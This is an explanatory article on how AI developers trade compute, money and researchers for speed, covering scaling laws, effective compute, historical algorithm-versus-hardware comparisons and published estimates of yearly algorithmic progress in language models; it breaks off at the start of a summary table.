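# Trading compute, money and talent for speed in AI: when better algorithms can outweigh better hardware

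## What does it mean to trade compute, money and talent for speed?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) spend heavily on the chips that train and run their systems, and on the people who work out how to build them. The computation that the chips supply is called *compute*. To get a more capable system, a developer can pay for more compute or find a method that gets more out of the compute it already has. Speed here means how soon a developer reaches a given level of capability. A developer can trade one resource for another by, say, using fewer chips and better researchers to reach that level on the same date, or it can spend more on both to reach it earlier.

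A developer can trade between researchers and chips only up to a point, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the same budget has to pay for both. Better algorithms can be compared with better chips, which provide more computation per dollar, or with higher spending on chips. Algorithms may improve faster than chips do and still count for less than a rival's much larger budget.

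### Training compute and the scaling law

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Developers measure the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule of thumb that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens thus takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP. A model with 9 billion parameters that reads 185 billion tokens uses about 10²² FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, ten thousand times as much, according to the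 *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss of each one. Loss is a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It fell along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute grew, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Such a regularity is a *scaling law*. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced a model named Chinchilla, drew on more than 400 training runs and added a floor, the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor because text is partly unpredictable. The published constants turned out to be faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the problem to rounding and to a fitting procedure that stopped too early, and they refitted the formula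 to 240 data points that they recovered from one of the paper's graphs:

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

For any compute budget, one split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss (about 20 tokens per parameter). With that split, the formula gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Distance above the floor of 1.82 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 0.49 |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 0.32 |
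| 10²³ | 2.03 | 0.21 |

A model with a loss of 2.31 is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. At a loss of 2.03, the choice is among seven or eight. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining distance to the floor. The improvement is predictable, but each further reduction of the same size costs more, so a method that can replace extra compute is worth paying for.

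Nobody has derived these curves from first principles in a form that holds everywhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the scaling law as a local empirical model because different experimental conditions give different slopes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to low-compute runs and tested it on runs with up to fifty times the compute. The predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew.

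Customers and governments care about what a model can do, not its loss. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses *performance* for direct measures such as loss, and *capabilities* for the real-world problems a model can solve. Performance rises continuously with compute, while a capability such as writing working code may appear fairly suddenly.

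### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

A team can find a better way to train a model, such as a new architecture, a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) or cleaner data. *Algorithmic efficiency*, A, is the training compute that a stated baseline needs to reach a given result, divided by the compute that the new method needs to reach the same result. If the baseline needs 10²² FLOP to reach a loss of 2.14 and the new method needs 3.3 × 10²¹, then A is about 3. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, prefers the term *software progress* for growth in A, because much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

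Multiplying A by C gives *effective compute*, the amount of compute the baseline method would have needed for the same result. Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early estimate of its growth in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They imagined scaling up the models of 2012 to match the systems of 2018, with the necessary extra parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The compute of the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold over that period and efficiency about 25-fold, so effective compute had grown about 7.5 million-fold. They flagged the estimate as speculative, and the factor of 25 did come from only one image-recognition task.

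For a single change in method, the corresponding quantity is the *compute-equivalent gain*. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C without the change, and measure its performance.
2. Train with the same C and the change, and measure the new, higher performance.
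3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach this higher performance without the change.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In the numerical example, a run of 10²² FLOP reaches a loss of 2.14 with the old method and 2.08 with the new one. The old method would need 3 × 10²² FLOP to get to 2.08, so the gain is a factor of 3.

Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to techniques that developers add after the main training run. One of their cases is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took roughly 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, so the gain on those tests exceeds 20. That does not make Toolformer as useful overall as a model with 20 times the compute, because a calculator helps with sums, whereas more training compute tends to help with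 nearly everything.

Gains of this size are rare in general-purpose training. Epoch AI, in an article on algorithmic advances, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. Five independent gains of 1.2 would multiply to about 2.5. But real gains may not be independent, and Hernandez and Brown warn that they may combine in ways that are hard to predict.

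### A saving or extra capability

On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, the baseline method traces a rising line. A better method shifts that line to the left, which also puts it above the old one. A developer can then reach the same capability with less compute, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*, or greater capability with the same compute, which they call the *performance effect*. With a threefold efficiency gain, a developer with 10²² FLOP can reach a loss of 2.14 using a third of its compute, or a lower loss of 2.08 using all of it.

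A small company that wants last year's capability can use a better algorithm to reach it with less compute. A company at the frontier usually uses the algorithm to build a more capable model, and adds more compute as well. A published method can therefore help both newcomers and the leader advance.

The two readings do not always go together. Distillation, in which a model trains on the outputs of a larger or stronger one, can make an existing capability very cheap to reproduce, but Epoch AI points out that it does not by itself let a developer go beyond the best model it has to copy from. Similarly, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that the cost of scoring 50% on a test could keep falling for years while the best score anyone can reach stays at 75%. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* raises an ambiguity in the definition as well. The factor by which 2020 methods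 would need more compute to match a 2024 model may differ from the factor by which 2024 methods reduce the compute needed to match a 2020 model. The two factors are guaranteed to be equal only if the lines are parallel.

### From money to capability

The conversions run in this order:

- Money buys chips and people.
- People and experimental compute produce better methods, which raise A.
- Methods and training compute, A × C, produce capability.

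How many FLOP a dollar buys depends on a chip's rental price, its peak speed, and its utilisation, which is the share of that speed a training run uses. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that a common Nvidia chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, runs at 15% to 35% utilisation, and rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 10²² FLOP run in the example would then cost about $22,000, and a 10²⁶ FLOP run about $220 million.

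Better hardware provides more FLOP per dollar, while more hardware means spending more dollars at the same rate. For a developer's next model, doubling either the price-performance of its chips or its budget doubles C. But rivals can buy the new chips too, so a general fall in the price of computation need not change who leads, whereas a larger budget helps only the company that has it. Google and Amazon are partial exceptions because they design chips of their own and, as Pilz and colleagues suggest, probably pay less for them than outsiders do. Budgets are growing fast. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

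Companies can also spend money on researchers. Pilz and colleagues argue that companies with large compute budgets tend to find new methods first because they can afford large teams and attract the strongest people. These companies have also become less willing to publish. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. A method that stays secret raises A for only one company, and in that respect it is more like a larger budget than a better chip.

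A researcher's idea is worth little until someone tests it. Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale, and only experiments of some size can show which ones work. Developers therefore use compute for three things: experiments, the final training run that produces a model, and inference, which means running finished models for customers and staff. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute and $1.8 billion on inference. These figures include a projection for the final quarter because they are based on documents that investors saw that September.

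Denain and Wu calculate that final training runs took only 9.6% of the $5 billion. They found shares of 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their compute spending. The rest paid for experiments, for generating artificial training data, and for models that were never released. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP probably differ because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Even so, much of the cost of a threefold gain in A is in the experimental budget, which a comparison of final training runs leaves out. How far additional researchers could make up for a smaller experimental budget depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution between the two.

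### How far behind less compute puts a developer

Take two developers with the same methods, one of which has a tenth of the other's training compute. Its effective compute is then also a tenth. Suppose that it buys no more chips and that algorithmic efficiency grows g-fold a year. After t years its effective compute has grown by a factor of gᵗ, and it reaches the leader's present level when gᵗ = 10. Solving for t gives

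t = ln(10) / ln(g)

A tenfold gap causes a delay of 2.1 years at g = 3 and exactly one year at g = 10. For a gap of any other size, that size replaces the 10 in the formula. The delay grows with the logarithm of the gap, so a hundredfold gap only doubles it, to 4.2 and 2 years. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that published estimates of g run from 3 to 60, and at 60 a tenfold gap would cause a delay of less than seven months.

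By the end of this time, the trailing developer has only reached the point where the leader started, and the leader has been using the better methods too. Epoch AI observes in an article on competition between AI companies that a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold when both sides gain equally from a new method. The delay shrinks, however, if both keep buying chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a growth rate of fivefold a year for the training compute of the most compute-intensive models. If efficiency also grows threefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and a tenfold gap amounts to a delay of about ten months.

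It is generous to assume that developers have equal access to methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that one developer can need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability. If the leader's private methods are twice as efficient as its rival's, a tenfold gap in chips becomes a twentyfold gap in effective compute, and the delay at g = 3 rises from 2.1 to 2.7 years.

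The formula also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so that the old and new lines on the graph stay parallel. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption in its main estimate of progress but acknowledges that methods might change the slope instead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes the assumption, based on experiments where the largest gains grew with the amount of compute. If that pattern holds for today's models, a developer with few chips gains less from each new method than the leader does. If efficiency only doubled each year at the smaller developer's scale, that developer would need 3.3 years to cover a tenfold gap, even if the leader's efficiency tripled each year.

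## Did better algorithms beat better hardware in earlier fields of computing?

In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Its main example was a production-planning problem supplied by Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher. The problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute by 2003. Grötschel attributed a speedup of roughly 1,000 times to faster processors and roughly 43,000 times to better algorithms. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) object that the council generalised from a single kind of problem, which may not be typical.

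Several older fields of computing have records long enough to check whether better algorithms beat better hardware. Many of their problems also have one provably right answer, so researchers can time an old program and a new one on the same task.

### The crossed test

Timing a 1988 program on a 1988 machine and a 2003 program on a 2003 machine shows total progress, but doesn't separate the gains from hardware and algorithms. The cleanest way to separate them is to run the old program on the new machine and the new program on the old machine. If the new program on the old machine finishes first, algorithms contributed more.

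Suppose new software cuts a job's running time by a factor of S and new hardware cuts it by a factor of H. A job that used to take time T then takes T/H with only the new hardware and T/S with only the new software, a ratio of S/H. By Grötschel's factors, the old program would take 30 days on the new machine and the new program would take about 17 hours on the old one, so the speedup from better algorithms would be 43 times the speedup from better hardware. This assumes that S is the same on both machines.

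### Linear and integer programming

Grötschel's problem was a linear program, in which the goal is to find the quantities that minimise a cost within limits on resources, where the cost and the limits are weighted sums of those quantities. In an integer program, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline assigns to a route, which makes the problem much harder. Software that finds the best answer is called a *solver*.

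Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, describes a measurement that matches Grötschel's figures. In late 2002 he ran the 1988 version of the commercial solver CPLEX on a planning model with 1.6 million variables, using a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. It took 29.8 days. On the same machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, a measured speedup of about 43,500 times from 1988 to 2003. Multiplying 29.8 days by a round hardware factor of 1,000 gives 82 years, so the famous 82-year figure looks like a calculation rather than the result of a run on a 1988 computer.

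Bixby ran a much broader test for integer programming. He tried the CPLEX versions of 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 real-world problems and found a 29,530-fold speedup. Adding the later gains of Gurobi, a rival solver, brings the total since 1991 to a factor of about 1.3 million, or 1.8 a year, without any help from hardware. Bixby says that today's solver on a 1991 machine would beat the 1991 solver on today's machine by a factor of about 300, which implies that hardware improved by a factor of about 4,300, or 1.4 a year. The comparison is hypothetical, and he probably divided one gain by the other instead of running the solver on a 1991 computer.

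Hernandez and Brown point out that Bixby was chief executive of Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains. They also note a bias in the other direction, because the test stopped any run that reached a time limit. The older solvers probably reached it more often, which made them look better than they were.

An average over many problems also hides the ones that stayed hard. Integer programming is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. *Operational Research* (2023), a review of the field, mentions a family of "market split" problems that proved especially difficult for the standard approach, even as researchers routinely solved practical problems with thousands of variables.

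In 2022, Koch and colleagues separately compared solvers from 2020 with solvers from about 2001. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) surveys several fields, including their results, and concludes that better algorithms are often worth a doubling of compute every one to two years, although some fields stagnate. Bixby's factor of 1.8 a year, a doubling about every 14 months, is within that range.

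The timing of the gains complicates any forecast from these rates. Bixby attributes a jump in 1998 to a "theoretical backlog". Mathematicians had been publishing since the 1950s on cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers, but until 1998 commercial solvers mostly relied on a simpler search. Part of the progress recorded in the 1990s therefore came from building old ideas into good software. In linear programming, Bixby sees little progress since 2004.

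### A crossed test with real machines

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran new solvers on an old computer and old solvers on a new one. The solvers were programs for Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of logical conditions. The old computer was a 1999 machine with a 467 MHz Pentium III, and the new one was a 2019 server. Three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 attempted the same 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each.

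| Average share of problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 46.8% | 95.5% |

New solvers on the old machine solved 46.8% of the problems, while old solvers on the new machine solved 40%. But each group solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one of its three solvers could solve. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware, with no clear winner.

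Starting from old solvers on the old machine, new software alone raises the share of problems solved by 20.5 percentage points and new hardware alone raises it by 13.7, but the two together raise it by 69.2, about twice the sum. Some of this may reflect the difficulty of the 200 problems, because the results measure the share solved rather than speed. The individual solvers give better evidence that the two kinds of progress depend on each other. Of the three modern solvers, MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new machine (195) and the fewest on the old one (77), while Glucose solved the fewest on the new machine (188) and the most on the old one (106). Among the old solvers, the new machine raised siege's total from 37 problems to 93, but Grasp's only from 73 to 76.

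So the gain from new software depends on the machine and is not a fixed factor S. Fichte and colleagues suspect that developers had tuned some modern solvers closely to modern hardware. Their experiment also leaves out progress in parallel hardware. The 1999 machine could not do much work in parallel, so they used only solvers that run one step at a time, which made no use of the new machine's ability to run many steps at once.

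### Chess and five other fields

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) looked for the same pattern in SAT, the board games chess and Go, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (which includes integer programming) and machine learning. Overall, she estimated that algorithmic gains were 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains, which is considerable but well short of "vastly exceeded".

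Chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent can expect to win about three-quarters of the points in a match. In 1970s experiments with a program named Belle, searching one level deeper added about 200 Elo points, though stronger programs gained less. Each extra level required a machine about six times as fast. Grace attributes about half of the total improvement to hardware, but calls the estimates very noisy.

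On equal hardware, version 4.1 of the chess program Rybka was rated about 200 points above version 1.1, the best program of 2006. By comparison, the average program gained 120 points in 2008 when the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which publishes a rating list, doubled the processor speed of its test machines, quadrupled the number of cores and moved to a 64-bit operating system. The association introduced a new version of Rybka at about the same time, so someone looking only at the top rating could not have told which change caused the large jump.

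The answer depends heavily on which problems are chosen. In SAT competitions, where organisers pick the problems before the results are known, Grace found that performance improved by 5% to 15% a year. Surveys that chose their problems afterwards showed much faster progress. She thinks Grötschel's example was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups". A report that argued for funding large simulations claimed that algorithms for simulating magnetic materials gained seven orders of magnitude between 1970 and 1995, while computers gained only three. That example may also have been chosen because it showed large gains.

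Grace also found that SAT solvers improved faster on harder problems. She compared the best times for industrial and handcrafted problems in successive competitions. Solvers became about 9% quicker a year on problems that had taken less than a second, and 24% quicker a year on those that had taken more than 100 seconds.

### Why larger problems gain more

Suppose a shop wants to find duplicate names in a list of n customers. It can compare every name with every other in roughly n² steps, or sort the list and compare only neighbours in roughly n log n steps. An algorithm's *complexity* is how the number of steps grows with n. A chip twice as fast halves the time for any list, but sorting helps more as the list gets longer. The last column below shows how long the shop would have to wait for the same gain from hardware if chips doubled in speed every two years.

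| Names (n) | Steps with n² | Steps with n log₂ n | Gain | Equivalent wait for faster chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 13 years |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 | 31 years |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 30 billion | 33 million | 50 years |

Sherry and Thompson measured this effect across computer science. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to assemble 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one problem, such as sorting. They counted an improvement only when a new algorithm had a lower worst-case complexity, and compared the yearly rate of improvement with the growth in a standard benchmark of processor speed.

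For problems of size 1,000, only 18% of algorithm families improved faster than hardware, compared with 30% at a size of one million and 43% at one billion. The median family improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year at these three sizes, and it overtook hardware only at a size of about one trillion. Even at large sizes, just under half of the families had improved little or not at all. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because a method whose steps did not grow exponentially with problem size replaced one whose steps did, and no realistic improvement in chips could have matched those gains.

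Hardware became faster smoothly, while a typical algorithm family had one or two large improvements after its first algorithm, with long gaps between them. An extreme case is the problem of finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum. In 1977 the first solution took n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Researchers cut that to n², then to n log n, and by 1982 to n, where progress stopped because a program has to read each number at least once. Integer-programming solvers seem to improve much more steadily, but Hernandez and Brown explain that this is partly an effect of averaging over many problems.

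Worst-case complexity is an imperfect guide to speed in practice. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes the ellipsoid method for linear programming, which guarantees an answer in a reasonable number of steps but has never performed well on real computers. Researchers got far better results by switching to new versions of the dual simplex algorithm, which lack that guarantee. Sherry and Thompson's method would not count that switch as progress. It could also make the opposite error and count an impractical algorithm as progress. The fastest known ways to multiply matrices, for example, have so much fixed overhead that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented them. They checked for this problem in the 65% of algorithm families for which they could reconstruct the number of steps, and found it rare.

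### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) draws what seems to be the opposite conclusion from the history of AI. He argues that over 70 years the most effective methods, by a large margin, have been general ones that use computation. Researchers tend to work as if the available compute were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of chess or speech into their programs. This helps for a while, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, there is enough of it for a simpler method to win. Nielsen writes in his notes on the essay that expert knowledge loses "again and again" to search and learning.

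If Sutton is right, a developer should be wary of paying researchers for clever methods that a larger computer will soon make obsolete. Yet the search and learning methods he favors are also algorithms that someone had to invent. A faster chip also does little for a program that cannot use the extra speed, as Grasp's gain of only three problems shows. In the passage reprinted in *The bitter lesson of AI research*, Sutton calls for researchers to build in "meta-methods" that can discover the complexity of the world for themselves. His argument is about which algorithms to look for, and it doesn't settle how much past progress came from algorithms.

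His argument does expose a weakness in the crossed test. A method that makes good use of abundant compute may do badly on an old machine, so the test can undervalue the methods he recommends. MapleSat19 was the best solver on the 2019 machine but the worst of the three modern solvers on the 1999 machine.

### What carries over to machine learning

The solver records show that algorithms can improve as fast as chips for decades. Grace's warnings about hand-picked examples apply to AI as much as to SAT. Sherry and Thompson expect algorithms to matter especially in machine learning because its datasets are so large. Their percentages do not apply to machine learning, however, because they excluded methods that give approximate answers, as nearly all machine learning methods do. Experiments on language models are needed to show whether gains there also grow with scale.

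Algorithmic progress is also harder to measure in AI. OpenAI notes that classic problems such as sorting have a clearer measure of difficulty than machine-learning tasks. A solver that finds the best production plan in a second instead of a day only saves time, while a better way of training a language model usually changes what the model can do. Measuring algorithmic efficiency in FLOP avoids this problem and removes the chip from the comparison, but it doesn't capture how well a method suits a particular chip, which mattered a lot for the SAT solvers.

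The crossed test also doesn't show where the new algorithms came from. Robin Hanson, in *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas, most of them hard to explore on the computers of the day. Better hardware then lets researchers try more of them. If he is right, some of the improvement that the test attributes to algorithms is due to the hardware used to develop them.

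The largest difference is that AI developers buy more machines as well as better ones, whereas all of these comparisons are between one machine and a better one. In integer programming, algorithms improved by a factor of 1.8 a year and hardware by 1.4. AI algorithms that improved as fast as Bixby's solvers would contribute more than better chips, but less than the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the largest models.

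## How fast do AI algorithms improve, and how is it measured?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress in language models exceed the 1.8-fold yearly gain that Bixby found for integer-programming solvers. Their central values run from threefold to sixteenfold a year, but some error ranges begin below twofold and end above fiftyfold. Each figure is a value of g, the yearly growth factor of algorithmic efficiency in the delay formula. Some studies instead report T, the number of months it takes for the compute needed for a fixed result to halve. Since g = 2^(12/T), a halving time of 8 months gives a g of 2.8, usually rounded to 3, and one of 3 months gives 16.

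Researchers have measured g by rerunning an old task with newer methods, by tracking the least compute anyone has used to reach a given score, and by fitting a statistical model to the performance, compute and dates of many systems. Rerunning a task gives the cleanest comparison but is affordable only for tasks that are small by current standards.

### Rerunning a fixed task

Hernandez and Brown chose AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, as their target. They re-implemented popular open-source models from later years and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the task took 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. For translating English into French, a 2017 system needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 system to reach the same quality, or about fourfold a year. Because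 they counted operations rather than hours, faster chips could not inflate either figure. But the two rates differ too much for either to be a safe guide to language models, and both targets are now very old.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has become a similar target for language models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, and credits algorithms with the whole fall. But training time also depends on the number and speed of the chips, so the figure measures software alone only if the hardware stayed the same. If hardware had contributed a factor of 10, software would have contributed the remaining factor of 70, or 1.8-fold a year.

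The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, avoids this problem by fixing the hardware. Contestants train a small language model to a set loss, roughly that of the smallest GPT-2, as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. By January 2025, they had cut the time from 45 minutes to just under three. That fifteenfold gain came entirely from software, but some of it came from getting more operations per second out of the same chips, for example with less precise arithmetic, which counting FLOP would miss. Contestants also tuned everything to one small model and one target, so developers of large general-purpose models can't expect to improve at the same pace.

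A comparison between two models trained with equal compute needs no correction for hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models to convert this improvement into an equivalent increase in compute, and found a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Over five years, that compounds to about 30-fold to 3,000-fold. The estimate would be too high if gpt-oss-20b learned from the outputs of a larger model, because its training compute would then leave out some of the compute that produced its abilities.

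### Following the least compute

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, looked at models released between 2023 and 2025. The analysis combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used tests. It works like this:

1. Choose a score, such as 30.
2. Go through the models in order of release, and keep each one that reached the score with less training compute than any model before it.
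3. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates, and fit a straight line.
4. Read the yearly fall from the slope. At a score of 30, compute fell by 1.22 orders of magnitude a year, which is a factor of 10^1.22, or about 17.

Scher repeated this for twelve scores from 5 to 60. The median rate was 16-fold a year. An average of the slopes, weighted by Scher's judgement, was 57-fold, which is the source of the 60 in the title.

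The individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. At a score of 50, the line connects just two models, released five weeks apart. The 30,000-fold rate, at a score of 45, comes from six models released within seven months. Converting such short periods into yearly rates magnifies whatever was unusual about one model. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would come to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year. Scher's main result excludes Grok 4.

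Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that two other models were responsible for the result. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 were widely believed to have used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model of similar ability would look like a great advance. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that claim. He still thought the method overstated progress, but agreed that threefold a year was too low for what Scher was measuring.

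Scher measured *catch-up* progress, or how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once someone has reached it. Unlike the leader, followers know that the result is possible, may know how it was done, and can train on the outputs of the leader's model. Progress at the frontier is how much further the best developers could get each year with the same compute. It could be slower, and it is harder to observe because measuring it requires knowing what would have happened if someone had scaled up the old methods. The catch-up rate could therefore badly mislead someone trying to forecast next year's best model.

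### Fitting a statistical model

A statistical model can use every system with known compute, including the many that set no record. *Algorithmic progress in language models* takes the Chinchilla formula for loss and adds the date:

L = L₀ + a / (N·e^(nt))^α + b / (D·e^(dt))^β

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, L₀ is the floor, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The other letters, a, b, α and β, are constants, while n and d are the yearly rates of progress. Better methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has. Each year they multiply the effective number of parameters by e^n and the effective amount of data by e^d. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows each year by a factor of

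g = e^(n+d)

even if nobody buys another chip. The time in which it doubles, and in which the compute needed for a given loss therefore halves, is T = 12 × ln 2 / (n + d) months.

Nobody can observe d directly, so researchers estimate βd and β from data and divide the first by the second. β measures how quickly the last term of the formula shrinks as developers use more data, and βd measures how quickly it shrinks each year with the amount of data unchanged. Suppose β is 0.37, so that ten times as much data cuts the term by 57%, and that a year of better methods cuts it by 33%, which makes βd equal to 0.4. Then d is 0.4 / 0.37 = 1.08, and the year's better methods had the same effect as using 2.9 times as much data. If methods made no better use of parameters (n = 0), effective compute would double in 7.7 months. Because d is calculated by dividing by β, an error in β also makes the estimated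 rate of progress wrong.

The researchers collected more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 and had all the necessary figures for about 231. They used each model's loss on two long-established test texts, Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank collection, and took no more than three models from any one paper. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Combining the estimates from several versions gives 7.5 months, with a much wider range of 1.7 to 22.5 months. The headline result is a halving time of about 8 months, or a threefold improvement a year. The abstract gives a range of 2 to 22 months, which is a 64-fold to 1.5-fold improvement a year.

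The researchers found no strong evidence that progress had sped up or slowed down over the period, though their test was too weak to detect a modest change. They also warn against extending the trend over many years. Their estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in the data.

Several versions of the formula let α and β change over time, so that the gain from better methods would depend on the scale of training. They predicted the omitted models almost as well as the preferred version did, so the data are not enough to tell whether there is a single yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that gains grow with compute, which implies that there is no single rate. Cunningham and colleagues summarise its result as a gain of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale.

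*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures test performance instead of loss. Its researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability number for each model. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(C) + b

where k is the return to more training compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models that Meta had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Three such families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods was therefore worth a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, in training compute. When the researchers looked at the models with the highest b instead, they got a central estimate of ninefold.

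This calculation divides yearly progress by k, the return to compute, so the result depends heavily on k. The required training compute falls fourfold a year using the k from LLaMA 2 and twentyfold using the k from LLaMA 3.1. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Including the statistical error within each model family, the estimates range from no progress to a fiftyfold reduction a year.

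*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses another measure of ability, the time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks an AI system can complete. The paper models the time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms. Epoch AI gives the paper's estimate of algorithmic progress as threefold a year, with a range of 2 to 40, while Cunningham and colleagues give it as 3.5-fold.

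*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes two other, similar figures, a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei of about fourfold a year and an estimate of about threefold from *Price of Progress*, a study of AI prices. Prices fall when chips get cheaper as well as when software improves, so the study divided out the fall in hardware prices. It also looked separately at open models, because competition between companies can lower prices without any technical progress.

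### The estimates side by side

Anson Ho, who co-led the paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI in 2026. His best guess is that algorithms improve tenfold a year once all training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from one day to the next.

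| Source | What it covers | Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Rerunning a fixed task | 1.7 (44 in total) | None |
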